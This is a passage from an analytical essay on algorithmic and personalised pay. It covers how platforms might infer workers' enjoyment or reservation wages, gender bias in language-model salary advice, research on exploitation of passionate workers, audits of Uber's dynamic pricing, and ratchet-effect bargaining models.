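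More offers of the same kind don't help. Suppose the platform tries every wage from $10 to $19, and A and N both refuse $10 and $11 but accept everything from $12 up. This establishes their reservation wages, but their records are identical. Economists call this an identification problem because two explanations fit the data equally well, and collecting more of the same data wouldn't change that.

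Workers can accept $12 for reasons other than enjoyment or poor alternatives. One may have a $20 job starting next month but rent due on Friday. Another could earn $20 across town but believes that $12 is the going rate. In an experiment reported in *Gender Differences in Negotiations and Labor Market Outcomes*, Cortés, French and colleagues (2024) gave college students information and found that it affected how women negotiated by changing their beliefs.

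People may also accept a first offer because it doesn't occur to them to ask for more. *Pushing the Envelope* (Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia, 2025) reports two field experiments with more than 3,100 job seekers in the American technology sector. Light encouragement led more of them to negotiate and raised their pay. Without it, some would have accepted less, even though they liked the job just as much and had the same alternatives.

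An employer that wants to pay as little as possible doesn't need to tell these cases apart. If its software predicts that N will accept $12 and N does, the prediction is correct. The efficiency case for personal pay also depends only on reservation wages. But the argument from equal reward depends on the distinction, as does any defence of A's $13 on the ground that A receives the rest in pleasure. Even if the software predicted every acceptance correctly, that would not support this defence.

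### Comparisons that could separate A from N

The most useful evidence comes from one person choosing between two tasks. Suppose the platform also offers N a neutral task, copying figures from receipts. N's rent, qualifications and beliefs about pay elsewhere are the same whichever task N picks, so they can't easily explain the choice.

| Evidence | A | N |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest pay accepted for birds | $12 | $12 |
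| Choice between birds and receipts, both at $19 | Birds | No preference |
| Pay for receipts that would draw them away from birds at $19 | More than $27 | More than $19 |
| Best alternative minus lowest pay accepted for birds | $8 | $0 |

When two tasks pay the same, someone's choice between them shows which they prefer, but not by how much. A's habit of opening the bird recordings first is evidence of a preference only if the other tasks pay as much per hour. If the platform pays by the recording, a quick worker might open them first because they earn more per hour that way.

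The platform could measure the preference in dollars by varying the gap in pay at random, so that the gap doesn't coincide with something else, such as a weekend rush when people are tired. But the test is expensive. To learn that A's enjoyment is worth $8, the platform has to offer A about $27 for copying receipts. It also has to repeat the offer, because people choose inconsistently and get bored with tasks they used to like. In their call-centre study, Mas and Pallais could estimate how tastes varied across many applicants without establishing what any one applicant would give up.

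Knowing someone's alternatives would also work, since the software could subtract the reservation wage from what the person could earn elsewhere and treat the difference as enjoyment. But any error in the estimated alternative becomes an error in the estimated enjoyment. If the software assumes that N could earn $20 an hour, because most people with N's work record can, it will credit N with $8 an hour of enjoyment. If N can't take a $20 job, perhaps because N has no car or has to collect a child at three o'clock, that figure will be too high.

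Economists use similar reasoning to study whole firms. *The Pay and Non-Pay Content of Job Ads* (2024) estimates the value of each employer's amenities by comparing where people choose to work with what they earn there. A firm that attracts staff despite low pay probably offers something else they want. It may also just recruit harder, so the paper separates the two effects. The resulting estimate is for an employer and is based on many people's choices, so it doesn't measure what one employee enjoys.

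The same paper mentions research by Jäger and colleagues, who asked workers what they would expect to earn if they lost their job and compared the answers with what happened in the labour market. An AI negotiator would need to know what N expects to earn elsewhere to understand why N accepts $12, and would need to compare that with what N could really earn to tell whether N is misinformed.

The platform could instead ask people directly. *Just Ask Them Twice* (2023) uses people's stated chances of choosing one job over another to estimate what non-pay features are worth to them. Applied to government jobs, the method suggested that close to 15% of people valued the amenities at more than the average public-sector wage. Tastes differed widely, and some people valued private-sector jobs just as highly. But much of the value of a government job lay in its stability, which people may want because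 they fear poverty, so an answer about the whole job would still mix enjoyment with need.

Survey questions can also fail to measure the strongest preferences in money. In *What is Work For?*, the fifth of people who preferred their job to any guaranteed income on offer never named a figure they would accept. The paper therefore repeated its analysis with assumed figures of up to 200% of salary. A personal discount would matter most to these people, and they would have an obvious reason not to answer candidly if their employer used the survey to set pay.

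### What everyday signals can show

A platform is more likely to rely on records it already has. Quick acceptance suggests that an offer is comfortably above someone's reservation wage. A $19 offer is $7 above the reservation wage of both A and N, so both might accept within seconds. People also hurry when they expect someone else to take the job first. Speed would be more informative if the software compared how quickly one person accepted different tasks at the same pay and time of day.

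Refusing an offer shows that a worker's reservation wage is above it, and accepting shows that it isn't, but neither shows why. A driver may turn down a trip because of the fare, the destination or the end of a shift, so Uber's rejection rates are weak evidence of which trips drivers enjoy. It is more useful to compare which tasks a worker refuses and accepts at the same pay. If A turns down traffic recordings and accepts bird recordings in the same hour, both at $19, A probably prefers the bird recordings.

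Doing extra work seems like stronger evidence of enjoyment because it is optional. To test how people decide when to stop, Horton and Chilton hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to click back and forth between two bars on a screen, a task chosen partly because it was "not obviously fun". Each block of clicks paid less than the one before, and workers could stop after any block. If they cared only about pay and time, the pay rate at which they stopped would reveal their reservation wage. The median estimate was $1.38 an hour.

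The estimates changed a good deal when Horton and Chilton changed the pay, though they should have stayed about the same. Some people seemed to be working towards a target, and several preferred totals divisible by five. Someone with a target keeps working because they are close to reaching it. On the bird platform, a worker who does two extra hours every Thursday might love birds, or might be $38 short of the rent. It would help to know whether the worker stopped doing extra hours once they had enough money, but the platform can't see their bank account.

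A friendly tone can be a way of bargaining. In *A Lab-Based Study of Gender Gaps in Asking, Accommodating and Subsequent Outcomes* (Alamaa and Säve-Söderbergh, 2025), people negotiated pay for the same laboratory job. Women asked for less and were more accommodating, which made agreement more likely but led to lower salaries. Most of the difference in outcomes disappeared once the researchers controlled for the first request. Software that classified the women's manner as enthusiasm for the job would give the wrong explanation for their lower pay.

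A calm response to a low offer is no better as evidence of enjoyment, especially when the offer comes from software. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) assigned 382 people to work under human, AI or mixed management. The AI manager gave lower performance ratings and cut wages by 40%, yet the workers stayed as motivated and felt as fairly treated as before. The researchers attribute this to a weaker emotional reaction to assessments by an AI system. Workers who don't complain to an AI negotiator might have complained to a person about the same cut.

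People's comments about a task are more specific than their tone. A told the chat assistant that the bird recordings were the best part of the week. N would have no reason to say that unless cheerful workers got more jobs. But the remark doesn't show whether A would give up $1 an hour or $8 for that work, since the best part of a dull week may not be worth much.

Emotion recognition software, which the European Union bans from most workplaces, tries to infer feelings from faces, voices or other physical signs. Even if it worked perfectly and detected that A was happy while listening to a warbler, it would still have to establish that the warbler was the cause, rather than a message from a friend or the end of the shift. Some people show pleasure more readily than others, so a quiet enthusiast could earn more than an expressive colleague who liked the work less. A smile also doesn't show how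 much pay someone would give up to do the work.

Combining these signals could improve the software's guesses, but only if someone has checked the signals against a separate measure of enjoyment, such as choices between equally paid tasks. If the software is trained only on accepted and rejected offers, more signals will help it predict reservation wages, but not which of two people with the same reservation wage is enjoying the work.

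### Guessing preferences from gender

AI systems can also infer what people want without observing their behaviour. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked language models for advice on behalf of job candidates who differed only in gender. In the first of two experiments, they sent 6,000 open-ended requests from candidates who stated their gender. The candidates were 35 or 45 years old and worked as marketing managers, computer systems managers or management consultants. On average, the models told men to ask for $2,408 more than they told women to ask for.

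The models' advice to women and men also differed in what to negotiate over. Advice to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support, and advice to men contained 89% of the mentions of work with clients. None of the candidates had mentioned children or said what they wanted from the job.

The second experiment split 80,000 requests equally among four models: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. This time only names and pronouns indicated gender. All four models recommended higher salaries for men, by an average of $5,820. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude, or from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its average size.

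Each model also ranked 25 terms of employment by importance. The odds ratios below compare the models' odds of ranking a term higher for women with their odds of ranking it higher for men. A ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high for women, and a ratio below 1 means they were higher for men.

| Term | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
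| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Severance pay | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Shares or share options | 0.61 |

Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference. Born and colleagues then asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with being a breadwinner or a caregiver. The models tended to favour the caregiving terms for women and the breadwinning terms for men. The strength of this tendency had a correlation of 0.71 with the strength of people's associations.

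The models could be defended as predicting real differences, since women may value flexibility more on average. Born and colleagues reply that applying an average to someone who has revealed nothing about their own preferences is statistical discrimination, even if the average is accurate. They add that those preferences partly reflect past workplace norms and expectations about who will look after children. They also cite research in which the differences shrank when people could clearly see how much later pay they would give up for family-friendly terms.

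The experiments tested advice to candidates, not offers from employers, and didn't measure whether anyone would follow the advice. The figures cover four models and reflect mostly American assumptions. But an employer's AI negotiator that made the same guess could do more direct harm. It might offer a woman remote work in place of part of her salary, and take her acceptance as proof that she wanted it.

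People draw different conclusions from the same behaviour too. Chotiputsilp, Kim and Van Effenterre (2026), in *Negotiation, Employer Demand, and Gender Disparities*, hired 493 recruiters to help a software company settle pay for applicants. Each recruiter assessed 16 candidates who had countered an informal offer of $130,000. The researchers randomly assigned each candidate's name and counteroffer, which was either within the company's salary range of $115,000 to $155,000 or above it.

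When candidates asked for more than the range allowed, recruiters recommended paying them about $14,600 more. They also estimated that these candidates had outside offers worth about $13,200 more and earned about $12,200 more in their current jobs. Real counteroffers may contain such information, but these were random, so they contained none. An AI negotiator makes the same kind of inference when it estimates someone's alternatives from the way they bargain.

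Asking for more raised the recommended salary by about the same amount for men and women, but affected their career prospects differently:

| Effect of asking for more than the range | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high on technical skill | +3.4 points | No clear change |
| Rated high on teamwork | +3.0 points | No clear change |
| Recommended for a senior position | +11.6 points | +5.8 points |
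| Rejected | +3.3 points | +5.9 points |

Chotiputsilp and colleagues used a statistical model of the recruiters' decisions to calculate the best counteroffer, which was about 12% above the initial offer for women and 20% to 30% above it for men. A woman who asks for less may therefore be responding sensibly to how employers treat her. Software that took her modest request as evidence that she likes the job or has poor alternatives would then be wrong.

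Some recruiters read that the company had published its salary range in the advertisement. Among recruiters who did not read this, asking for more raised a woman's chance of a senior recommendation by 11 percentage points less than a man's. Among those who did, the difference was about 2 points. According to the researchers' model, publishing the range reduced the difference by limiting recruiters' discretion, and hardly changed their beliefs about the candidates. A fixed pay range can therefore limit the damage from a bad inference without correcting the inference.

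### Passion and poor treatment

An employer who correctly believes that someone loves their work may still draw the wrong conclusion about how to treat them. *Understanding contemporary forms of exploitation* (Kim, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) reports seven studies and a meta-analysis of how people judge the treatment of passionate workers. Duke University's announcement of the research, *Love your job?* (2019), reports more than 2,400 participants across eight studies.

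In one study, people read about an artist whose boss asked him to leave a day at the park with his family, or to clean the office bathroom. They considered the request more legitimate if the description said he was strongly passionate about his job. In another study, participants found it more acceptable to exploit artists and social workers, whose jobs people associate with passion, than to exploit shop assistants and debt collectors.

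Two beliefs helped explain these judgments. Participants assumed that passionate workers would have volunteered for the extra work, and that work is its own reward for them. Both beliefs resemble the reasoning behind a personal discount. The first confuses what people might choose to do with what an employer may require. Gold (2019) reports in *Duke Fuqua's Kay* that Kim and colleagues see nothing wrong with letting people spend more time on work they like, but object when a manager, who controls promotions, asks for more because the worker enjoys the job.

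Participants also made the reverse inference, from poor treatment to passion. In the seventh study, they read about a doctoral student and a supervisor. When the supervisor verbally abused the student and set unreasonable deadlines, participants thought the student was probably more passionate. Kim and colleagues connect this with a wish to see the world as fair, and so to believe that someone who puts up with bad treatment must be getting something out of it. In their eighth study, the tendency to excuse poor treatment of passionate workers was strongest among people who believed that the world is just.

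Participants in these studies judged unpaid, excessive or demeaning work, so the results don't show how much less anyone would pay a passionate person by the hour. Bae and Woolley (2026), in *Managers Allocate Additional Tasks to Intrinsically Motivated Employees*, found a similar pattern among managers, who tend to give extra tasks to people who seem to enjoy their work. According to Northeastern Global News' *The downside of managers relying too heavily on ‘intrinsically motivated’ workers* (2026), when choosing who would get extra work, 55% of managers in one study picked whichever of two real employees they considered more motivated by enjoyment, even after the researchers accounted for performance and experience.

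In a laboratory version, two employees competed for a $5 bonus by entering data for eight minutes. A manager had to give one of them an extra task that took time away from the competition. Most managers (74%) gave it to the employee who had reported more enthusiasm for the work, so only about 30% of the enthusiastic employees won the bonus.

Managers also misjudged how people would feel about the extra tasks. They expected job satisfaction to fall by 0.2 points, but the intrinsically motivated employees reported a fall of one point. Bae and Woolley call this mistake motive oversimplification, the belief that someone who enjoys their main work will enjoy other tasks too. It would be the same mistake to assume that A will enjoy listening to traffic because A loves warblers.

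Managers can also mistake a lack of complaints for willingness. Quartz describes a manager in the research who needed someone to take notes at a regular team meeting. When nobody else seemed interested, she tended to choose one of two staff members who were good at it and, in her words, "don't appear to mind". *Managers exploit loyal workers more than less committed colleagues* (2023) reports that supervisors also give more unpaid work to people they think are loyal.

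A pay system that learned from decisions like these could repeat them. If managers gave enthusiastic workers more to do for the same money, their records would show lower pay per task for those workers. Software trained to imitate the managers would learn that pattern without any instruction to exploit anyone. A language model could also learn to treat work as its own reward from the way people write about vocations, although none of these experiments tested this in a pay system.

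People tend to infer passion from poor treatment, which makes the risk worse for N. Suppose N stays on the platform for a year at $12 because nothing better turns up. A human reviewer sees from the record that N has put up with low pay without complaint and labels N as dedicated. The software learns to associate that pattern with enjoyment and makes low offers to other people who fit it. They accept for the same reason N did, and their acceptances become further examples of dedicated workers. An employer could interrupt this cycle by training the software on workers' choices between tasks at equal pay, but ordinary payroll records don't include those choices.

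## What happened when platforms began setting pay by algorithm

Ride-hailing companies used to pay drivers by a formula that anyone could check. Chen, Luo and Yuan (2024), in *Driving the Drivers*, give the rates that one company used in a large Asian city in 2018. A midday trip cost the rider 10 units of the local currency, plus 0.38 per minute and 1.9 per mile, and the driver received 79.1% of the total. A driver who took someone five miles in 15 minutes could work out that the rider had paid 25.2 and that the driver's share was about 19.9.

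For years, Uber kept a fixed share of each fare in Britain, at first 20% and later 25%. According to *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), Uber announced "dynamic" pricing in London in February 2023 and seems to have extended it to the rest of the country by that summer. Its software now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately, so Uber's share can change from one trip to the next.

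Uber made a similar change in many American cities in 2022. In *More transparency with Upfront Fares* (2022), Uber told drivers in parts of California that they would see the estimated fare, pickup point and destination before deciding whether to take a trip, and that the fare would no longer depend on "fixed time and distance rates alone". After the change, drivers could no longer check how Uber had arrived at the price.

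Uber's *Upfront Fares, explained* gives a general list of what goes into an offer. The software considers the length, duration, start and end of the trip, how busy both areas are, how likely the driver is to get another trip quickly, and past demand and earnings in each area. The list includes nothing about the individual driver. Based on these factors, a trip to a quiet suburb might pay more than an equally long trip to a busy airport, since the driver may have to come back with an empty car.

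### How the complaint arose

Drivers and campaigners suspected that the list was incomplete. Dubal's fieldwork is the best-known account of their suspicions. She says in Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions* that she spent almost a decade studying drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area. She argues that people with the same skills, working at the same time in the same places, can earn very different amounts. She also cites Uber research that found drivers who work longer hours typically make less per hour.

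Dubal sees this as price discrimination moved from customers to workers, and she thinks it extends beyond ride-hailing. Amazon, for example, pays delivery drivers partly through bonuses and scorecards that software calculates. Her fieldwork is good evidence of what unpredictable pay does to the people who live on it, but weaker evidence of why a driver received a particular offer, because neither the driver nor Dubal could see the reason. She also worked with drivers who were organising to improve their conditions, and they may have been unhappier with their pay than most drivers.

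In The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch discussed whether Uber might tailor pay to what drivers would accept for a ride. He had no evidence that it was doing so, but said "the real problem is the secrecy", because nobody outside the company could check.

WFDD (2023), a public radio station, carried a story about two brothers, both Uber drivers, who compared their phones and found that Uber was offering them different pay for nearly identical jobs. They could only guess at the reason. One innocent possibility is that they drove different kinds of cars, because Uber was paying drivers of electric vehicles an extra $1 a ride.

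More careful comparisons run into similar problems. Consumer Reports had volunteers request the same trips at almost the same time, and compared what riders paid with what drivers received. Uber objected that the riders and drivers had been in the same room. Drivers' pay depends partly on how far they travel to the pickup, so the test left out part of what they normally earn. To show that pay is personalized, a researcher has to rule out every difference between two trips except the driver.

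Two campaign groups, PowerSwitch Action and Gig Workers Rising, surveyed more than 2,500 Uber drivers. They concluded that algorithmic pay lowers drivers' wages and leaves them confused about what they will earn, according to San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber’s Black Box Fare System*. Surveys can show how common such complaints are, but not whether they are correct.

### Uber's answers

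Uber has denied the central accusation, telling reporters in 2023 that it "does not personalize fares to individual drivers" and doesn't use factors such as a driver's acceptance rate, the share of offers the driver takes. If that is accurate, Uber's fares don't work like the offer in the bird case, where the software lowered A's pay because of A's own record.

Uber has said much the same about people who deliver food and parcels. According to its *Delivery Fares Explained* (2025), the software that prices deliveries ignores "historical data specific to any individual". It uses anonymised records of deliveries in the area and sets higher prices for trips that are "less desirable or more burdensome to couriers". The software applies Adam Smith's principle, paying couriers more for unpleasant trips and, by implication, less for pleasant ones, whatever each courier likes. A platform can therefore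 use an algorithm to apply a market-wide discount without knowing anything about A.

The company's most recent American statement is narrower. In its *Algorithmic Transparency Report* (2026), Uber promises that it doesn't use personal data to personalise prices for individual consumers, and a footnote limits this promise to consumer products. Uber makes no such promise there about drivers' pay. It does state that dynamic pricing uses aggregated, anonymised trip patterns, which suggests that the earlier denial still holds. But it also mentions "tailored promotions" for drivers and couriers, so two drivers could receive the same fares and still earn different amounts if Uber offered one of them a better bonus.

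A remark by Uber's chief executive is harder to reconcile with the denial. Binns and colleagues quote a February 2024 investor call in which he described targeting trips to drivers "based on their preferences or based on behavioral patterns". He said the company's focus was on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

He may have meant only that Uber tries to send drivers trips they are likely to want. On the bird platform, that would be like showing A more bird recordings at the normal $19. But "the right price to the right driver" could also describe the $13 offer. Uber hasn't published its formula, so outsiders have to look for signs of personalized pay in what it pays drivers.

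### An audit of British drivers' pay

Binns and colleagues got data from inside the company through its drivers. People in Britain and the European Union have a legal right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that supports gig workers, helped 258 British drivers use this right. The drivers then shared their files, which covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

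A driver's hourly pay depends on which hours count. Uber counts the time spent driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger. A British employment tribunal also counted the time a driver spends logged in and waiting for a trip, and the Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. Binns and colleagues calculated hourly pay both ways for the years before and after dynamic pricing, adjusting for inflation but not for the cost of fuel, insurance or maintenance. The last row is the first row divided by the second.

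| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 | –14% |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 | –3% |
| Share of working time not spent waiting | 60% | 53% | –7 points |

Most of the fall in hourly pay therefore came from longer waits, not from lower pay while driving. Uber pays nothing for waiting time, so it can take on more drivers at very little cost. One driver in the project's workshops mentioned 10,000 new drivers on the road. More drivers competing for the same trips would mean longer waits even if Uber had never changed how it sets pay.

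Among the 114 drivers with monthly records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before. Binns and colleagues compare this with an earlier audit of the delivery platform Shipt, where a new pay algorithm also raised some workers' pay and lowered others'.

Uber's average share of each fare was still 25%, as Uber has maintained, but the median rose to 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It tended to keep a larger share of expensive trips, so the per-trip average understates its share of total fares. Suppose Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. Its average share is 25%, but it has kept £17 of the £50, or 34%. In the audit, the amount Uber had left after paying the driver rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour of driving.

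Drivers could not easily discover this. Uber stopped showing them what passengers paid, and it bars them from asking. One driver learned from a passenger that she had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32.

These results show how much drivers earn, but they give little evidence about whether Uber fits pay to each person. Another part of the audit is more useful for that. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 details, such as its distance, its duration and the time of day. A model trained on trips from 2021 explained 84% of the variation in pay in 2022. A model trained on trips from 2022 did far worse on 2023 trips than guessing the average every time, so what drivers had learned about which trips paid well was out of date.

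But a model both trained and tested on trips from 2023 explained 86% of the variation, the same share as a year earlier, and a model trained on 2023 trips did equally well on trips from 2024. So the new system still mostly paid according to the trip, which counts against the idea that pay had become largely personal. This doesn't rule out a modest personal discount. Long trips pay so much more than short ones that trip length accounts for most of what any such model explains. If Uber's software took 5% off everything it offered one driver, the model's score would barely change.

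The audit has other limits, most of which Binns and colleagues acknowledge. Britain has about 100,000 Uber drivers, and the 258 in the audit had all signed up with a campaigning organisation, perhaps because they already had problems with Uber. It also can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in passenger demand, traffic or the number of drivers. Still, the pay figures come from Uber's own files, so they are more reliable than drivers' recollections.

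Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, reports that Worker Info Exchange International has filed a court claim in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven European countries. The claimants estimate that affected British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021.

### A comparison of American markets

Uber's switch to the new pay system in 2022 didn't reach every market at the same time, which let the economist Jyotsana Kala estimate its effect. Kala's *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* uses a method called staggered difference-in-differences, which compares the change in pay where Uber had switched with the change over the same period where it hadn't. For example, if pay per trip fell by 50 cents in a city that switched and rose by 50 cents in cities that didn't, the method would put the effect of the switch at minus $1. This assumes that pay would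 have changed by the same amount everywhere without the switch.

Kala finds that algorithmic pay lowered drivers' average earnings per trip and made pay more unequal between drivers. Earnings per trip fell more for drivers who rejected fewer offers. Algorithmic pay also shortened drivers' waits between trips and lowered passengers' fares. In an interview for UC Irvine's *Jyotsana Kala* (2026), she calls the results the first empirical evidence of algorithmic wage discrimination, and says the inequality among drivers is in tension with the benefits for passengers.

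Kala has asked readers not to cite the preliminary paper. The public abstract gives the direction of each effect but not the size, so it is hard to judge how much money is at stake or how precise the estimates are.

Kala interprets the results to mean that Uber's software estimates each driver's reservation wage from the offers they accept and reject, then adjusts later offers to match. Drivers who rarely refuse appear to have a low reservation wage, so the software offers them less. Uber denied this practice in 2023, but it would produce the pattern in the results, where the drivers who refuse least lose the most.

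The same pattern could arise without personalized pay. Suppose Uber used to pay $16 for a certain kind of trip and now offers every driver the same mixture, half at $12 and half at $18. A driver who accepts everything now averages $15 a trip, while one who turns down the $12 offers averages $18. Pay has become more unequal, and the driver who refuses less earns less per trip than before, even though both drivers received the same mixture of offers. To distinguish this from Kala's explanation, a researcher would need to see the offers that drivers refused as well as the ones they accepted, and check whether drivers who refuse less received lower offers to begin with.

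Uber started showing drivers the fare and destination at about the same time as it changed how it set pay. Seeing these details lets drivers pick trips that suit them, which alone could change waiting times and widen the gap between choosy drivers and the rest. A driver who starts to receive poor offers will also probably reject more of them, so a rejection rate measured after the switch is partly a result of the new pay system.

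Lower pay per trip doesn't necessarily mean lower pay per hour. A driver who earns $15 for a trip that takes half an hour, including the wait, makes $30 an hour. If pay falls to $14 but a shorter wait cuts the total time to 28 minutes, the driver still makes $30 an hour. Drivers who accept most offers may lose the most on each trip but make up some of the difference by waiting less between trips.

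That might explain an apparent conflict between Kala's result and the British audit, in which drivers whose hourly pay held up tended to accept slightly more offers than those whose pay fell. Binns and colleagues measured pay per hour in the audit, while Kala measured pay per trip, so they could both be right.

The studies disagree more clearly about waiting times and fares. In Britain both rose, while Kala finds that the switch reduced both in the United States. Kala's study is better designed to show what the pay system caused, because the British audit had no places with the old system for comparison. The British results could reflect a surge in recruitment that had little to do with the algorithm. If Kala is right, the American results give some support to the efficiency case for personal pay, although part of the benefit comes from paying less to people who would have worked anyway.

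### Does any of this measure enjoyment?

None of these studies isolates enjoyment. A driver who refuses very few trips might enjoy the work, like A, or lack alternatives, like N. At most, the studies offer evidence on whether platforms fit pay to the lowest amount each worker will accept.

Drivers also accept trips because they worry about losing work. Those who took part in the British workshops suspected that Uber's software stopped sending them trips if they had just turned some down. One described thinking that he had "better accept whether it suits me or not". Uber says drivers can decline any request without penalty, but if drivers believe otherwise, their acceptance rates partly reflect that worry.

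If Uber's software works the way Kala thinks it does, it would cut pay by the same amount for an enthusiast and for someone short of money. People who defend A's $13 offer by saying that A receives the rest in pleasure therefore can't use Uber as an example. The evidence is more useful to critics who worry about N, because a system that learned from acceptances would take the most from people who feel least able to refuse.

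To isolate the effect of enjoyment, a study could compare workers with the same record of accepting offers and the same alternatives, and test whether those who showed more liking for a task later received lower offers for it. Ride-hailing isn't ideal for this, because most trips involve much the same work and differ mainly in pay, distance and destination. A platform with many kinds of task, such as transcription, translation and sound recording, would give workers more chances to show what they like.

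### The same rates but different trips

Platforms can also make pay unequal without setting individual rates. The company that Chen and colleagues studied, which they call Platform X, applied the same fares to all drivers but gave them unequal access to trips. Each driver had a score that depended on how much they had worked over the previous 30 days, with extra points for certain hours. When a rider requested a trip, nearby drivers with higher scores had priority.

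Unlike Uber's drivers, these drivers knew the rules. The app showed them their score, how it compared with other drivers' scores in the city, and the formula for earning points. It also told them that a higher score meant higher priority.

Chen and colleagues analysed every completed weekday ride-hailing trip in the city in December 2018. They classed 59% of the 40,104 drivers on Platform X as high-performing, based on their hours rather than their skill. These drivers had worked at least two hours in a row at midday or at night on eight or more of the month's 21 working days. In the same hour of the same day, they earned about 8% more than the others. They received 7% more trips and spent about 10% less time waiting, and their passengers cancelled slightly less often. The two groups worked in much the same districts, so better knowledge of where to find passengers is unlikely to explain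 the gap.

The scoring system gave the company a cheaper way to fill unpopular hours. Instead of raising pay at those times until enough people were willing to work, it could promise that anyone who worked then would get more trips at better times. Chen and colleagues point out that a company which could pay each driver exactly their reservation wage would have no use for this, because it would already have taken the drivers' whole surplus. Offering priority for trips is useful to a company that can't do that, for instance because the law sets a minimum payment for each ride.

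They then used a model of the market to estimate what would happen without the priority system. If fares stayed the same, the platform's revenue would fall by 12% and the total surplus of riders, drivers and the company by 7%. About a tenth of the high-performing drivers would switch to more flexible schedules, and those who switched would be 3.5% better off. If the company could change its fares, it would raise them by almost 8%. Drivers from outside the city would tend to lose, because they usually work long hours anyway and so benefit from the priority. These modelled predictions are less certain than the 8% gap in pay, but they suggest that even a transparent system with equal rates can move money between groups of workers.

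Platform X rewarded commitment, unlike the platform in the bird case, which penalised it. A driver who loved the job and worked long hours would have earned more per hour at Platform X, because the company wanted people to work at unpopular times and was willing to reward them for it. The same record of someone's behaviour can therefore raise or lower their pay, depending on the company's goals.

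A company could still use priority to profit from enjoyment. Suppose the bird platform pays everyone $19 an hour for bird recordings and $15 for traffic recordings, which A finds neither pleasant nor unpleasant. It gives an hour of birds only to people who also do an hour of traffic. A agrees, because the two hours bring $34 in pay and $8 of enjoyment, or $42 in total, compared with $40 for two hours at the $20 job. Without the condition, A could have spent one hour on birds and one at the $20 job, which would be worth $47, so the condition leaves A $5 worse off. D, who values the birds at only $2 an hour, goes back to the other job. The platform applies the same rates and rule to everyone and doesn't need to find out who enjoys what.

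## How workers respond when showing enjoyment costs them pay

A opened the bird recordings first because the order didn't seem to matter. Once A finds out that this habit helped cut an offer from $19 an hour to $13, A can start each shift with traffic recordings, wait a few minutes before accepting bird work, and tell the chat assistant that bird recordings are tedious. Economists call it the ratchet effect when workers hold back or hide information because revealing it worsens their later terms. In the classic case, a factory worker on piece rates slows down because one fast week would lead the manager to cut the rate.

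### Refusing now to earn more later

Suppose the platform is dealing with one worker, who may be A or D. A would identify birds for $12 an hour and D for $18, but the platform can't tell which worker it has. It offers an hour of work this month and another next month. The work is worth $19 an hour to the platform, which can't commit in advance to next month's offer.

If the platform starts at $12 and expects only A to accept, A can gain by refusing. The platform concludes that it is facing D and offers $18 next month, which is $6 more than A needs. If A accepts instead, the platform knows it has found A and offers $12 again. A will therefore reveal the truth only if the first offer makes up for losing that $6:

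lowest first offer that A will accept = $12 + d × $6

Here d is what a dollar next month is worth to A today. If A counts next month's money at half its value, d is 0.5 and the platform has to offer $15.

| How A counts next month's money | First offer needed | What happens next month |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $12 | The platform offers A $12 |
| At half its value | $15 | The platform offers A $12 |
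| At its full value | $18 | The platform still can't tell A from D |

If A is short-sighted, A accepts $12 both times. If A counts both months equally, the first offer has to be $18, which D would accept too, so the platform doesn't learn which worker it has. In the middle case, the first offer is $15, which A accepts and D refuses. The platform then learns which worker it has, but if it is D, the first hour of work goes undone, even though the work is worth $19 and D would have done it for $18.

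Kala uses the same structure to model Uber and a driver whose reservation wage is either low or high. In her model, Uber pays to find out which kind of driver it has only if drivers with low reservation wages are common enough. Their share has to exceed:

(value of the trip − high reservation wage) / (value of the trip − low reservation wage)

With the bird platform's numbers, that is $1 divided by $7. The platform would try to identify people like A only if they made up more than one in seven workers, and would otherwise pay everyone $18 in both months. Short-sighted drivers are cheaper to identify, so the threshold falls to one in thirteen, and drivers earn less on average. Kala concludes that drivers could raise their earnings by turning down some good offers early on.

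Kala assumes that a driver who is indifferent between accepting and refusing always accepts. Without that assumption, the platform could also offer driver A just over $12, and A would refuse just often enough to leave the platform unsure what a refusal meant. This would reduce what the platform pays to learn about A, but it would also learn less.

### Longer relationships

*Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) analyses a seller and a buyer who deal with each other repeatedly. Each purchase reveals something about how much the buyer values the service, and the two sides may be unable to promise not to take advantage of that information. A worker who hides enjoyment of a job to protect their pay is in the same position as a buyer who hides a strong liking for a product to keep its price down.

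Devanur, Peres and Sivan (2014) explain in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* that a seller who can't commit to future prices can do badly. In all but the last few rounds, the seller charges the lowest price that any buyer would pay. In their example, a fishmonger offers one fish a day to the same customer, whose value for a fish is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $1. A fishmonger who could fix every price in advance would charge 50 cents and expect to earn $25 over 100 days. One who can't commit earns only a small fixed sum, however many days the relationship lasts. One who promises never to raise the price after a purchase earns roughly $7 over the 100 days.

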